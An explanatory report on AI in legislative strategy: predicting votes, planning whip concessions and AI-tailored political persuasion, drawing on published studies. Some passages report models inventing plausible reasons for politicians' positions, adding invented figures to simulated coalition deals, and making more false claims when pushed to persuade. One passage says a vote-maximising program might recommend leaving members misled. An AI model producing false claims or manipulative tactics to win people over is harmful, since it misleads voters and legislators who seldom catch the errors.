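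Li and colleagues checked for this problem by swapping the names of members with different views. Accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%, which is good evidence that the model did not depend mainly on recognising the members. It could still have memorised how the parties split on a particular bill. The profiles also drew on Wikipedia pages from March 2024, after many of the votes, so they may have contained hints about how members voted.

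Kreutner and colleagues ran the test in which the model was least likely to have seen the votes in training. They chose Llama because its stated training cut-off came before the first vote they used, in January 2024. They acknowledge that they could not verify the cut-off and that the model might have seen votes on similar proposals.

### What the predictions rely on

When a model is given details about a legislator, much of the improvement in its predictions comes from knowing her party. Kreutner and colleagues found that a small version of Llama scored 0.681 when given only an MEP's name, barely better than always guessing the most common vote. Adding her national party raised the score to 0.722, and adding everything else, including her age, birthplace and country, raised it only to 0.728.

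In Li and colleagues' model, removing district data lowered performance by less than one percentage point, while separately removing personal details (which included party), sponsored bills or past votes lowered it by eight or nine points. Districts may still matter to members, because a member's past votes already partly reflect her district, and income and population figures provide little information about a particular refinery or crop.

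GPT-4o relied heavily on what the MEP had said. When Yang and colleagues removed the speech and left only the topic and the MEP's gender, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as chance. The model was therefore mostly identifying a position the MEP had already expressed. This is useful to someone with thousands of speeches to read, but a whip is rarely unsure about a member who has just explained her position in public.

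GPT-4o also made mistakes that a careful human reader would avoid. When one MEP complained that a policy's implementation had been slow but said that Parliament should go ahead, it predicted a vote against. It also took another MEP's sarcastic remark about the European Commission literally. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

Models have political leanings, which can affect their predictions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) measured these leanings by asking models how they would vote on 1,221 bills and resolutions if they were members of Congress, rather than how real members would vote. When they weren't given an MEP to play, the larger models that Kreutner and colleagues tested voted for all but four of the 47 proposals. When they played MEPs, they were most accurate for centre-left and liberal groups and least accurate for groups at either end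 of the spectrum. The best model almost never predicted an abstention, although about 6% of the real votes were abstentions.

### Parlex

The British government uses an AI tool called Parlex to anticipate legislators' reactions, but does not ask it to predict votes. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) built it for civil servants, and about 400 had registered for the pilot by December 2025. DSIT's transparency record, *Parlex* (2025), explains how it works.

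Each day, automated programs copy new material from Parliament's public databases. These include Hansard, the official record of debates, from 2020 onwards, and written questions to ministers from 2014. Parlex converts the text into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent meaning, so that passages about similar things have similar numbers. It converts an official's query in the same way and finds the passages with the closest numbers, a method called nearest-neighbour search. A search for "traffic calming" could therefore find a speech on 20mph limits that never used the phrase.

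Parlex then ranks the results and links each one to the original record. If the official wants a summary, Parlex sends GPT-4o the results and background on the parliamentarian and the official's role and task. GPT-4o writes a summary with citations, and a pink border marks it as AI-generated. Ministers' offices use Parlex to prepare for debates, and teams responsible for bills use it to gauge feeling towards those bills.

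The government has promoted Parlex as something more ambitious. Its publicity page, also titled *Parlex*, is headed "Forecasting parliamentary reaction through past debate analysis" and offers insights into how Parliament might react to a policy "if it were debated tomorrow". The press understandably took this to mean prediction. Holyrood's *UK Government to use AI to predict MP response to policy* reported that officials had tried the tool on proposals for 20mph limits and low-traffic neighbourhoods.

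When an MP asked about the data behind the forecasts, the minister described Parlex more modestly, as a search and analysis tool that involved no "novel forecasting system" (Murray, 2025, *Government: Artificial Intelligence*). According to the transparency record, Parlex is "not intended to predict the outcome of bills, policies, or elections" and may miss tone and the wider political context.

These later descriptions of Parlex are more accurate, because none of its steps calculates how likely an MP is to vote a particular way. But an official who uses the summary to judge whether MPs will accept a policy is still making a forecast, and much of the evidence is what Parlex retrieved. That evidence is uneven, because MPs with strong views are more likely to speak and new MPs have said little. It can also mislead, since a government backbencher who criticises a bill in debate may still vote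 for it.

It is hard to say how good the resulting judgements are. DSIT was still evaluating Parlex when it published the record. The publicity page reports interviews with three users, who took one to three minutes to research a parliamentarian and estimated that the task would otherwise have taken 30 to 60 minutes. That is a large saving if it holds up, but it doesn't show whether the judgements are accurate.

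### What the public record leaves out

Public records can reveal much about why a member might vote a certain way. Her district suggests which industries and voters she has to think about. Anyone who knew that Wyoming has oil refineries could have guessed why Harriet Hageman was worried about the ethanol bill. A member's committees show which subjects she works on, and her vote in committee is a good clue to her vote on the floor unless the bill changes in between.

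A legislator's past statements give her reasons in her own words, though she chose those words for an audience. Donations are harder to interpret because, as Hall and Deardorff pointed out, groups give most to members who already agree with them. A donation can therefore help predict a vote that it did not influence.

The record shows much less about promises and pressure. It would not show that a member had told her whip she would vote yes "if needed", or that a colleague had called in a favour. It also might not show what she wanted in return. Anna Paulina Luna wanted a commitment on voter identification in return for supporting the farm bill rule, which nobody could have found by studying the bill. According to Kreutner and colleagues, MEPs can be caught between their European group, which affects their influence in the parliament, and their national party, which decides whether they can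 stand again. Both memberships are public, but the record doesn't show which side pressed an MEP harder in a given week. Whips often know such things, though privacy law may limit what they can put into an AI system.

If asked to explain a legislator's position, a model will give a reason even when it has no information about the real one. Kreutner and colleagues found that models produced plausible arguments, with details from a politician's own life, for positions the politician had not taken.

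A correct prediction doesn't confirm the model's explanation for it. In an example from Li and colleagues, a simulated Republican votes for a coin to commemorate the Marine Corps, citing his respect for the armed forces, the veterans in his district and his leaders' support for the bill. The real member also voted yes, but his vote doesn't show whether any of those reasons influenced him. A lobbyist who built an appeal around the wrong reason could waste the meeting.

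### Predicting a vote and changing it

A lobbyist with a model that predicted every vote perfectly would know which members to worry about, but would still not know what to say to them.

A predicted chance near 50% describes the forecaster's uncertainty, not necessarily the member's, so it doesn't show that the member is open to persuasion. The moderate in the tax example had a predicted 45% chance of voting yes. She might be undecided, or she might have made up her mind weeks ago for reasons that her record doesn't show.

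Records of past lobbying are misleading because lobbyists choose whom to visit. For example, a lobbyist might have 100 allies in a legislature, 90% of whom will vote yes, alongside 100 other members, 30% of whom will. If he visits 80 allies and 20 others, 78 of those 100 members will vote yes, compared with 42 of the 100 he doesn't visit, even though the visits change no votes. A model trained on these records would correctly learn that visits predict support, but if it then recommended more visits, they would achieve nothing.

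Jacoby, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) present a set of equations for lobbying in *Mathematical Modeling, Analysis and Simulation Utilizing Machine Learning Tools*. In their model, undecided legislators move to yes or no at rates that depend on their colleagues, lobbyists and campaign donations, much as people catch a disease from those around them. The model came within 5% of the result of the House's 2009 vote on a major climate bill. But a single result can't show which influence mattered, because stronger lobbying combined with weaker peer pressure could produce the same total. An error of 5% is also too large to predict a vote this close. The bill passed by 7 votes, 219 to 212, and 5% of the yes votes is about 11.

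Lobbyists can also test arguments on simulated legislators, as they do informally when they rehearse a meeting with a chatbot, but a simulated legislator may respond for reasons that have nothing to do with the real one. When Kreutner and colleagues replaced the speeches about each proposal with speeches arguing the opposite, simulated MEPs from the far left and far right often changed their votes, while those from the centre-left and liberal groups mostly did not. It is more likely that the model is less consistent when simulating people whose views differ from its own leanings than that real hardliners are the easiest to persuade. The researchers note that differences in the speeches' style could also have contributed.

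Le and colleagues found another source of error in simulated negotiations between organisations affected by AI policy. They replayed 121 cases in which an agent had accepted a partner's proposal. The agent took the suggested action 5.8% of the time without the proposal, 35.5% with the partner's full pitch, and 40.5% when the researchers merely listed the action as an available option, with no argument. Testing only the pitch would have wrongly credited its arguments with the increase, since listing the option was enough to produce it.

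Some simulations are built on assumptions about what matters to legislators. In *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026), models play legislators who deal with interest groups and vote on 100 fictional bills. For a member with a district, the formula for a bill's value gives 70% of the weight to her district and 30% to her party, then subtracts a fixed 0.5 for a bill at its original size. Suppose her party supports a bill (+1) that would do moderate harm to her district (−0.5). Its value to her is 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 1 − 0.5 = −0.55, a loss. Swapping the two weights raises the value to +0.05, a slight gain. The researchers say that the weights are assumptions. Their simulation can help explore what follows from those assumptions, but a lobbyist can't use it to learn whether a real member cares more about her district or her party.

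To learn what changes votes, researchers need to compare legislators who received an appeal with similar legislators who did not. The most reliable way to do this is to choose at random who receives the appeal, so that the two groups differ only by chance. This is difficult in a legislature because few lobbyists would agree not to contact half of their targets, and members talk to each other, so an argument made to one soon reaches others.

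Even a good experiment would give an average effect across many members, but a close vote may depend on just three. The best evidence about those three is often what each tells her party whip it would take to win her vote.

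## Can a model plan which concessions to offer, to whom and in what order?

A whip who has asked every holdout what would win their vote can rarely grant every request, because concessions use up money and goodwill and some of them conflict. She has to find the set of promises that uses the least money and goodwill but still leaves enough members voting yes. Computers solve this kind of problem well when the inputs are right. In tests on simulated legislatures, the best language models draft proposals that win a simple majority about nine times in ten. The models do much worse when a proposal needs broader support, and the tests leave out most of what makes real whipping hard.

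### Reaching 218

A leader has 210 firm votes for a bill and needs 218. A broad amendment would win over 12 members but lose 6 existing supporters, leaving 216 votes. A narrower one would win over 9 and lose 1, reaching 218. A planner therefore has to estimate losses as carefully as gains.

An amendment can win a majority and still leave the bill without one. House Democratic leaders faced this problem in 1956, when they asked their members about a bill to fund school construction. According to Evans, the House then added an amendment by Adam Clayton Powell that denied the money to segregated school districts, and voted down the amended bill.

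If a leader has 12 possible concessions and can grant or refuse each, there are 4,096 possible packages. A computer can check them all in a moment. It is harder to plan for members who may not do what the whip expects. Suppose the leader chooses the narrower amendment, and each of the 9 new supporters has a 90% chance of keeping her word. The leader needs all 9, so the chance of reaching 218 is only 39%. With two more equally reliable supporters, it rises to 91%. This calculation assumes that members change their minds independently. In practice one bad headline can change several members' minds at once, so two spare votes offer less protection than the calculation suggests.

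### When a larger majority costs less

A leader facing an active opponent has another reason to want spare votes. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) showed that a majority larger than the minimum can take fewer concessions to build if the opponent always gets a last chance to break it up. Many earlier formal models had predicted that leaders would assemble the smallest majority that could win. The paper refers to "vote buyers", but in the example below a unit means a lawful concession, such as an amendment or a local project, not a bribe.

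In one example, a committee has 9 members and 5 votes win. The leader makes her offers first. The opponent then has 10 units to lure members away, and a member leaves only if the opponent's offer is higher than the leader's.

If the leader has k spare votes, her side has 5 + k members, and the opponent has to lure away k + 1 of them to defeat her. He will choose whoever is cheapest, so she should leave no member cheaper than the rest. She is safe if each member receives 10 ÷ (k + 1) units, because outbidding her for any k + 1 of them would then take more than his 10 units. Her total cost is:

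cost = (5 + k) × 10 ÷ (k + 1)

With no spare votes, the opponent can spend all 10 units on one member, so the leader has to give 10 to each of the five. With two spare votes, the opponent has to win over three members and split the 10 units among them, so the leader can hold each member with about 3.3 units.

On this formula alone, the leader should win over everyone, but the spare members probably like the bill less than the first five do. If each of them takes an extra 6 units to win over, the majority that requires the fewest units in total has seven members.

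| Members on the leader's side | Spare votes (k) | Units for each member | Cost of holding them | Cost of winning over spare members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| 7 | 2 | 3.3 | 23.3 | 12 | 35.3 |
| 8 | 3 | 2.5 | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 18 | 24 | 42 |

Any current language model can do this arithmetic, but the answer depends on the opponent's resources, which the leader usually has to guess. If the opponent had 4 units instead of 10, winning with six votes would take the fewest resources, and if the opponent had 20, eight would. Guessing too low is worse than guessing too high, because a leader who prepares for 10 units and faces an opponent with 11 will lose three members and the vote.

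Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, later found an error in the theory's condition for when a bare majority is cheapest. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, accepted the correction and repaired the result by assuming that the leader does not pay every member of her coalition. The error did not affect their main point, that a larger majority can cost less.

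The example also assumes that both sides know what every member wants, that the leader can divide concessions into any amount, and that only one bill is at stake. These assumptions often fail in Congress. The example gives the opponent the last move, but House leaders often have it because they can keep a vote open while they talk to holdouts, as they did for more than two hours on the farm bill rule.

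House leaders can also secure a spare vote more easily by getting a member to promise a yes vote "if needed". The promise protects them against a late defection, and if nobody defects, the member can vote no and please her district. More than two-thirds of the promises that Evans found date from 1997 to 2002, when the Republicans had small majorities. He notes that once leaders have 218 votes, they often have reason to let members under pressure at home vote against them. Leaders may therefore collect more promises than they need and still win narrowly.

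### Whom to approach first

The order of conversations can matter even when nobody is trading anything. Caillaud and Tirole (2007), in *Consensus Building*, modelled a sponsor who tries to persuade a group with evidence alone. Each member will either gain or lose from the proposal but does not know which. She can find out by studying a detailed report, which takes time, or vote on her first impression.

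Suppose a member could gain 10 or lose 10 from a proposal, and the effort of studying the report is equivalent to losing 1. Without the report, she will approve the proposal if she thinks she is at least 50% likely to gain, and oppose it otherwise. If someone gives her the report, she will study it if she puts that chance between 10% and 90%. Below 10% she will stay opposed without studying it, and above 90% she is already convinced.

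Now suppose that two members, Ann and Beth, must both agree. Ann initially has a 60% chance of benefiting and Beth a 40% chance, and anything that benefits Beth also benefits Ann. If Ann studies the report and finds that she would benefit, Beth's chance rises to 40 ÷ 60, or 67%, and Beth approves without reading it. The sponsor therefore succeeds 60% of the time, compared with 40% if he gave the report to Beth first. Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade, because one member's considered support leads another to agree.

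If Ann had started at 95%, she would have approved without reading the report, and Beth would have learned nothing new from her support. The sponsor would have had to persuade Beth directly, and his chance of success would have fallen to 40%. A whip who wants to reassure a doubtful member might therefore do better with the help of a respected moderate than with that of the bill's most enthusiastic supporter.

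In larger groups, the best person to approach first is usually the most favourable member whose endorsement would still change the pivotal member's mind, rather than the pivotal member. To identify that person, the planner needs to know who trusts whom, as well as how close each member is to voting yes.

The sponsor can sometimes do even better by leaving members unsure who among them has studied the report. Members may then approve a proposal that none of them has examined, though this tactic fails if they check with each other before voting. A program set only to maximise votes might still recommend it.

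Caillaud and Tirole leave out concessions and rival sponsors. Concessions give a leader further reasons to think about order, because members who learn what a colleague was promised may ask for more themselves. Suppose two holdouts would accept 2 units each and a third wants 4. If the leader settles with the third one first and the others hear about it, they may also ask for 4, which would raise the total from 8 to 12. The leader would do better to settle the smaller requests first. But the last holdout knows that her vote is pivotal, so she may ask for more than she would have accepted a week earlier.

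Leaders usually need to make changes to the bill's text before they make deals with individual members, because an amendment can affect every member's vote, including votes the leader has already secured. A promise about a later bill mostly affects the member who receives it.

### What real whip counts show

Like the Republicans of 1997–2002, some earlier House leaders usually started short of a majority. Evans made the same calculation for three earlier periods, again counting members of the other party who eventually joined the leaders' side.

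| Period | Average starting votes | Short of 218 |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–1972 | 181 | 37 |
| 1973–1982 | 192 | 26 |
| 1983–1994 | 208 | 10 |
| 1997–2002 | 194 | 24 |

On average, the leaders then gained enough votes from their own party to close the gap, though only just in the first period. The share of questions on which they lost outright fell from over 20% in 1955–1972 to 8% in 1995–2002.

Leaders sometimes avoided defeat by changing the bill or abandoning the vote. In May 1993 Democratic leaders asked their members about President Clinton's budget. It passed a week later, but only after the administration accepted major changes to a proposed energy tax and to spending on benefits. In 1966 and 1967 the leaders dropped proposals on picketing at building sites because their counts showed too little support. An AI planner therefore needs to be able to report that no acceptable set of concessions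 would win 218 votes.

The counts also show why planners often lack the information they need. During the 1960s, some southern delegations told the Democratic whips only how many of their members were for or against a bill, without naming them. James Wright, a Texas member who later became Speaker, told Evans that the members expected the whips to pass names to the White House and did not want President Johnson to lobby them in person. Members who expect a whip to use their answers against them have good reason to be vague, and a more capable model would not change that.

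Any plan also goes out of date quickly. Whips sometimes compiled five or more lists in the last day or two before a vote. Leaders also have to plan across many bills, since goodwill they use on one is not available for the next. The Republican majorities of 1995–2002 averaged 55.5 whip counts a year, compared with 9.3 for the Democrats in 1955–1972.

Whipping seems to affect which bills pass. In *Unbundling Polarization*, Canen, Kendall and Trebbi (2020) used House whip counts from 1977 to 1986 to separate members' own preferences from their parties' influence. They attribute about 40% of the polarization in voting to the parties. They estimate that without party control, several major laws, including the 1981 tax cut and the 1983 Social Security changes, would have failed or lost substantial support. *Political Parties as Drivers of U.S. Polarization*, by the same researchers, puts the parties'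 share at around 65% in 2018.

Canen and colleagues base these estimates on a simplified model in which a whip applies the least influence that will secure each vote, up to a fixed limit. Real whips have to guess that minimum, and an AI planner would have to guess it better. The estimates are good evidence that party pressure wins votes, but they don't measure how many more votes a better plan would win.

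### How language models do in tests

In 2022 Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a separate planning program, played the board game Diplomacy at the level of strong human players. Diplomacy players make and break alliances in private conversations, but unlike legislators, they don't have to write bills or answer to constituents.

Later tests of language models in bargaining produced mixed results. *Information Bargaining* (2025) reviews several of them. ChatGPT did well in one buyer-seller game, but another study found that models often struggled when they had to cooperate, and that the strongest models sometimes lost to weaker ones.

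*PoliCon* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests something closer to the threshold problem, using 2,225 records of debates and votes in the European Parliament. Each model received the issue, the positions of two, four or six parties, and a randomly assigned share of the seats for each party, and had to write a resolution that would pass. A second model, GPT-4o mini, estimated what share of each party would vote for the resolution.

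In one example, the task required a two-thirds majority for a resolution on milk prices. The party with 50% of the seats gave it half of its votes, the two parties with 20% each gave it 90% and 70% of theirs, and the party with 10% gave it 30%. The resolution therefore had the support of 60% of the parliament, which was enough only for a simple majority.

The researchers compared the models with a rule that simply copied the largest party's position. The table gives the share of resolutions that passed.

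| Method | Simple majority, two parties | Simple majority, six parties | Two-thirds, two parties | Two-thirds, six parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the largest party | 80% | 73% | 45% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 92% | 51% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87% | 93% | 52% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% | 90% | 53% | 58% |

The models did far better than the rule with six parties, but beat it by only 3 to 8 percentage points with two, as in the US Congress. Zhang and colleagues suggest the two-party tasks were harder because they had chosen the parties that disagreed most. They also found that successful resolutions usually relied on the largest party's support, and that the models were poor at uniting smaller parties against it. Newer models would probably score higher.

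The test's measurements are too coarse for a close vote. GPT-4o mini's estimates differed from real votes by an average of 1.36 points on a scale from 0 to 9, where each point stands for about a tenth of a party's members. For a party of 220, that is an error of about 30 votes, which is too large to distinguish a plan that wins 216 votes from one that wins 218. The models also wrote a single text for whole parties. They did not bargain with individual members or decide whom to approach first.

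*Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) simulated a longer negotiation and compared its outcome with that of a real one. After the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, three parties formed a government. The researchers used the parties' manifestos to train a version of Google's Gemma 3 model to argue for each one. The largest party's version also played the formateur, the politician who leads coalition talks. The simulated parties negotiated for four rounds on each of 22 policy areas.

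Over three runs, 10% of the provisions they agreed on matched the real coalition agreement, 36% matched it in part, and 54% did not appear in it. On education, 75% matched at least in part, but on finance and the budget only 28% did. Many of the unmatched provisions contained invented details, such as a target of spending 1.15% of national income on education. Another language model graded the provisions, and the researchers had not yet checked a sample of its grades against human experts' judgements. The real agreement could also have been in Gemma's training data.

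The weak result on budgets matters for whips because many concessions involve money. A promise with an invented cost could lose the vote of the member who receives it and anger the colleagues who have to pay. In early trials, Van Mulders and colleagues also found that a formateur without the partisan training favoured moderate parties, even though it had figures for each party's bargaining power. A whip who asked an ordinary chatbot how to divide concessions might get similarly slanted advice.

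Onami and colleagues came closest to simulating the contest that Groseclose and Snyder describe. In their simulated legislature, the interest group that would gain from a bill offers individual legislators contributions in return for yes votes, which bribery law forbids in real life. The opposing group sees these offers before making its own. Each group has a fixed budget.

The researchers removed one influence at a time to see how often a bill's outcome changed. Removing party discipline reversed the outcome for 29% of bills, and removing the interest groups' offers and briefings reversed it for 17%. Some of these reversals may be chance differences between runs. The direction of party discipline's effect also differed among the four models, so a whip who relied on any one of them could have drawn the wrong conclusion about party pressure. Discipline raised the share of bills that became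 law by 18 to 20 percentage points with two of the models and lowered it by 3 to 12 points with the other two.

The simulation also gives a rough measure of planning ability. A model playing the committee chair had to choose one of seven sizes for each bill, from dropping it to expanding it by half. It chose the size with the greatest combined value to the committee and the interest groups in only 25% to 50% of cases. The chair had heard members' preferences but did not have the formulas that determined the best size, and all four models were small. Neither this score nor the results on bills passed shows whether the interest groups spent their budgets well.

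### Dividing the work

A language model could do part of the job by reading a whip's notes, listing what each member has asked for and pointing out which requests conflict. An ordinary optimisation program could then search the possible packages of concessions, using probabilities that the whip has checked. This would avoid arithmetic mistakes and leave judgements about the members to someone who knows them.

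The program could also identify whom the leader should talk to next. In the opening example, the narrower amendment gets exactly 218 votes because it loses one existing supporter. If a small change of wording would keep her, the leader would have a spare vote, possibly with a much smaller concession than another holdout would require.

None of these studies used a model in a real whip's office, but researchers could run a partial test on old records. Evans's website, *The Data Archive*, links most of the questions in his House whip counts to the recorded votes that followed. A researcher could give a model one of these counts, ask which undecided members would vote yes, and check its answers against the recorded vote, provided the model had not memorised the result. The researcher could also ask whom the leaders should approach, but could not verify that advice, because nobody knows how the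 members would have voted if the leaders had approached someone else.

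## Does tailoring political messages with AI make them more persuasive?

Outside lobbying depends on persuading members of the public, and a language model makes it easy to write each of them a different message. Microtargeting means choosing or writing a message for one person or small group using data about them. Experiments show that models can change people's political opinions, and that they now do this better than skilled people in written conversation. Tailoring the message adds little to this effect. In the largest study, giving a model personal information about participants increased its effect by less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

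### Choosing the right comparison

Suppose a campaign wants to build public support for a bill. It randomly divides people into five groups, shows each group something different, and then asks whether they support the bill. The numbers in this example are invented.

| What the group read | Support for the bill |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| A human consultant's message | 44% |
| A model's best general message | 47% |
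| A model's message tailored to the reader | 48% |
| A model's message tailored to somebody else | 43% |

Tailoring added only 1 percentage point of support. The model's tailored message won 48% support, and its general message, which used no personal data, won 47%. Both were more persuasive than the consultant's message, which won 44%. Support was 40% with no message.

A company that sells microtargeting could truthfully advertise a gain of 8 points or 4. It could also claim 5 by comparing messages tailored to the reader with messages tailored to someone else, though most of that gap would come from the mismatched messages putting readers off.

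A gain of 1 point is also hard to detect. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone could easily shift the difference between two groups by 4 points in either direction. The campaign would need about 19,000 people in each group to reduce that margin to 1 point. Researchers need fewer people if they measure each person's opinion before and after the message. Even so, a small experiment that finds no gain from tailoring may have missed a real one.

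### Single messages

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) compared tailored messages with general ones from the same model. They asked 8,587 people in the United States for ten details about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. OpenAI's GPT-4 then wrote most of them a 200-word argument on one of four issues, using between one and nine of those details. They told it not to mention the details, so that readers would not notice the tailoring. Other participants read a general argument, an argument tailored to details that were not theirs, or nothing.

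The table shows how many points each kind of message added to support, compared with reading nothing.

| Issue | General message | Tailored message | Tailored to the wrong details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, the general message was slightly more persuasive than the tailored one, though the difference could be due to chance. On China and NATO, the general message was clearly more persuasive. Tailoring looks most useful on digital privacy, but messages based on the wrong details about the reader worked as well there, so knowledge of the reader can't explain the result. Giving GPT-4 more details about the reader also did not reliably make its messages more persuasive.

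Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument for a policy may be the same for most people. GPT-4 may also have misjudged what particular groups believe, or reduced them to stereotypes. In a later response to critics, *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that their result does not rule out effective tailoring by AI. They had tested one model with one style of prompt, and thought that later systems might do better.

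Other experiments have had mixed results. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, matched political ads to readers' personalities instead of their demographic details. The matched ads were more persuasive in the two studies that tested this, and the other two studies showed that software could produce and check such ads automatically. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that matched ads were still more persuasive when a pop-up told readers about the targeting.

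Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers measured. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence on microtargeting as mixed, and notes that participants in Simchon and colleagues' studies *judged* the matched ads to be more persuasive. Someone can think an ad is persuasive without changing her mind about the policy.

### A debate experiment and its correction

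The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from conversations. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people in the United States debate either another participant or GPT-4 in writing for ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Only some opponents could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

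When GPT-4 had details about the people it was debating, the odds that they would move towards its side were 81% higher than when they debated a human who had no such details. An 81% rise in the odds would turn a 50% chance into a 64% chance. Human opponents who saw the same details did no better than those who didn't.

The 81% figure combines the gain from using a model with the gain from tailoring. Without personal details, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22% compared with a human, a difference that could be due to chance. Dividing the two odds ratios, 1.812 by 1.219, gives 1.49, so the personal details raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%.

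Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this 49% gain was statistically significant, but they had made a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) revised the result. If tailoring had no effect, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing a difference this large, above the usual 5% threshold for significance. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 3% fall in the odds to a 128% rise. Each kind of opponent took part in only 150 debates, too few to estimate the effect precisely.

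The two experiments therefore conflict much less than they first seemed to. Hackenburg and Margetts compared GPT-4's tailored messages with its general ones, while the 81% figure comes from comparing GPT-4 with people. They also tested single messages, whereas Salvi and colleagues tested conversations, in which a model can use personal details to tailor its answers to someone's objections. GPT-4's writing style stayed much the same when it had those details, so Salvi and colleagues suspected that the details had changed which issues it raised. Researchers needed a far larger experiment to find out whether tailoring helps in conversation.

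### Conversations with 77,000 people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models. The models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

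Researchers tried three ways of tailoring the messages. The simplest was to tell the model what the participant already thought about the issue and why, in the participant's own words. They also trained models on earlier conversations together with people's opinions and nine personal details, such as age and party. Finally, they used all this information to choose among several possible replies.

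Across all three methods, tailoring added 0.43 points, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point. Hackenburg and colleagues found that untailored conversations shifted opinion by 8.5 points, so personal information made the models about 5% more persuasive. The study was large enough to show that the gain is real but small. Other changes had much larger effects.

| Change | Points added |
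|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Training a second model to pick the most persuasive reply | 2.3 |
| Holding a conversation instead of sending one message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Using OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 |

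The researchers trained the second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the first model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the second chose the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. The method added only about 0.6 points for the leading commercial models. The 2.3 points in the table apply to models that anyone can download and retrain.

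Models told to use facts were also more persuasive than models told to use techniques built around the listener. Moral reframing recasts an argument to fit the listener's values, and deep canvassing asks about the listener's experiences and builds on the answers. Models told to use either of these techniques were less persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. This is further evidence that the arguments themselves mattered more than how well they fitted the listener, though a better prompt might have made these techniques work.

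### Persuasive models made more false claims

The most persuasive models made many checkable claims in their conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 of these claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the share fell when the researchers pushed models to be more persuasive. The newer of two GPT-4o versions was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. When the newer version was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

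The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personal information. Such a system would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who started out opposed. It would make about 22 checkable claims in a conversation, and 30% of them, or between six and seven, would be inaccurate. The average conversation in the study contained about one inaccurate claim.

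The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Errors probably increased because a model producing as many facts as possible starts to include doubtful ones. The trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness may be avoidable, since training models to imitate earlier successful conversations made them more accurate without making them less persuasive.

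A campaign could therefore check a model's claims before using them and lose little. A later set of experiments showed that readers seldom catch the errors, so checking would be up to the campaign.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skilled people could persuade as well as an AI model. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations and used models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The table shows how far each group moved opinion on a 100-point scale.

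| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said in their place. They made more factual claims afterwards, but any improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

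The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its replies to match, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. An organisation that uses a model to send short messages might therefore lose much of this advantage.

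The models had instructions to argue from information, so these results show that AI was more persuasive than people, not that tailoring helped. The human conversations offer a hint that tailoring may not help, since persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, open questions or the other person's values were no more effective than those who relied on facts.

People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

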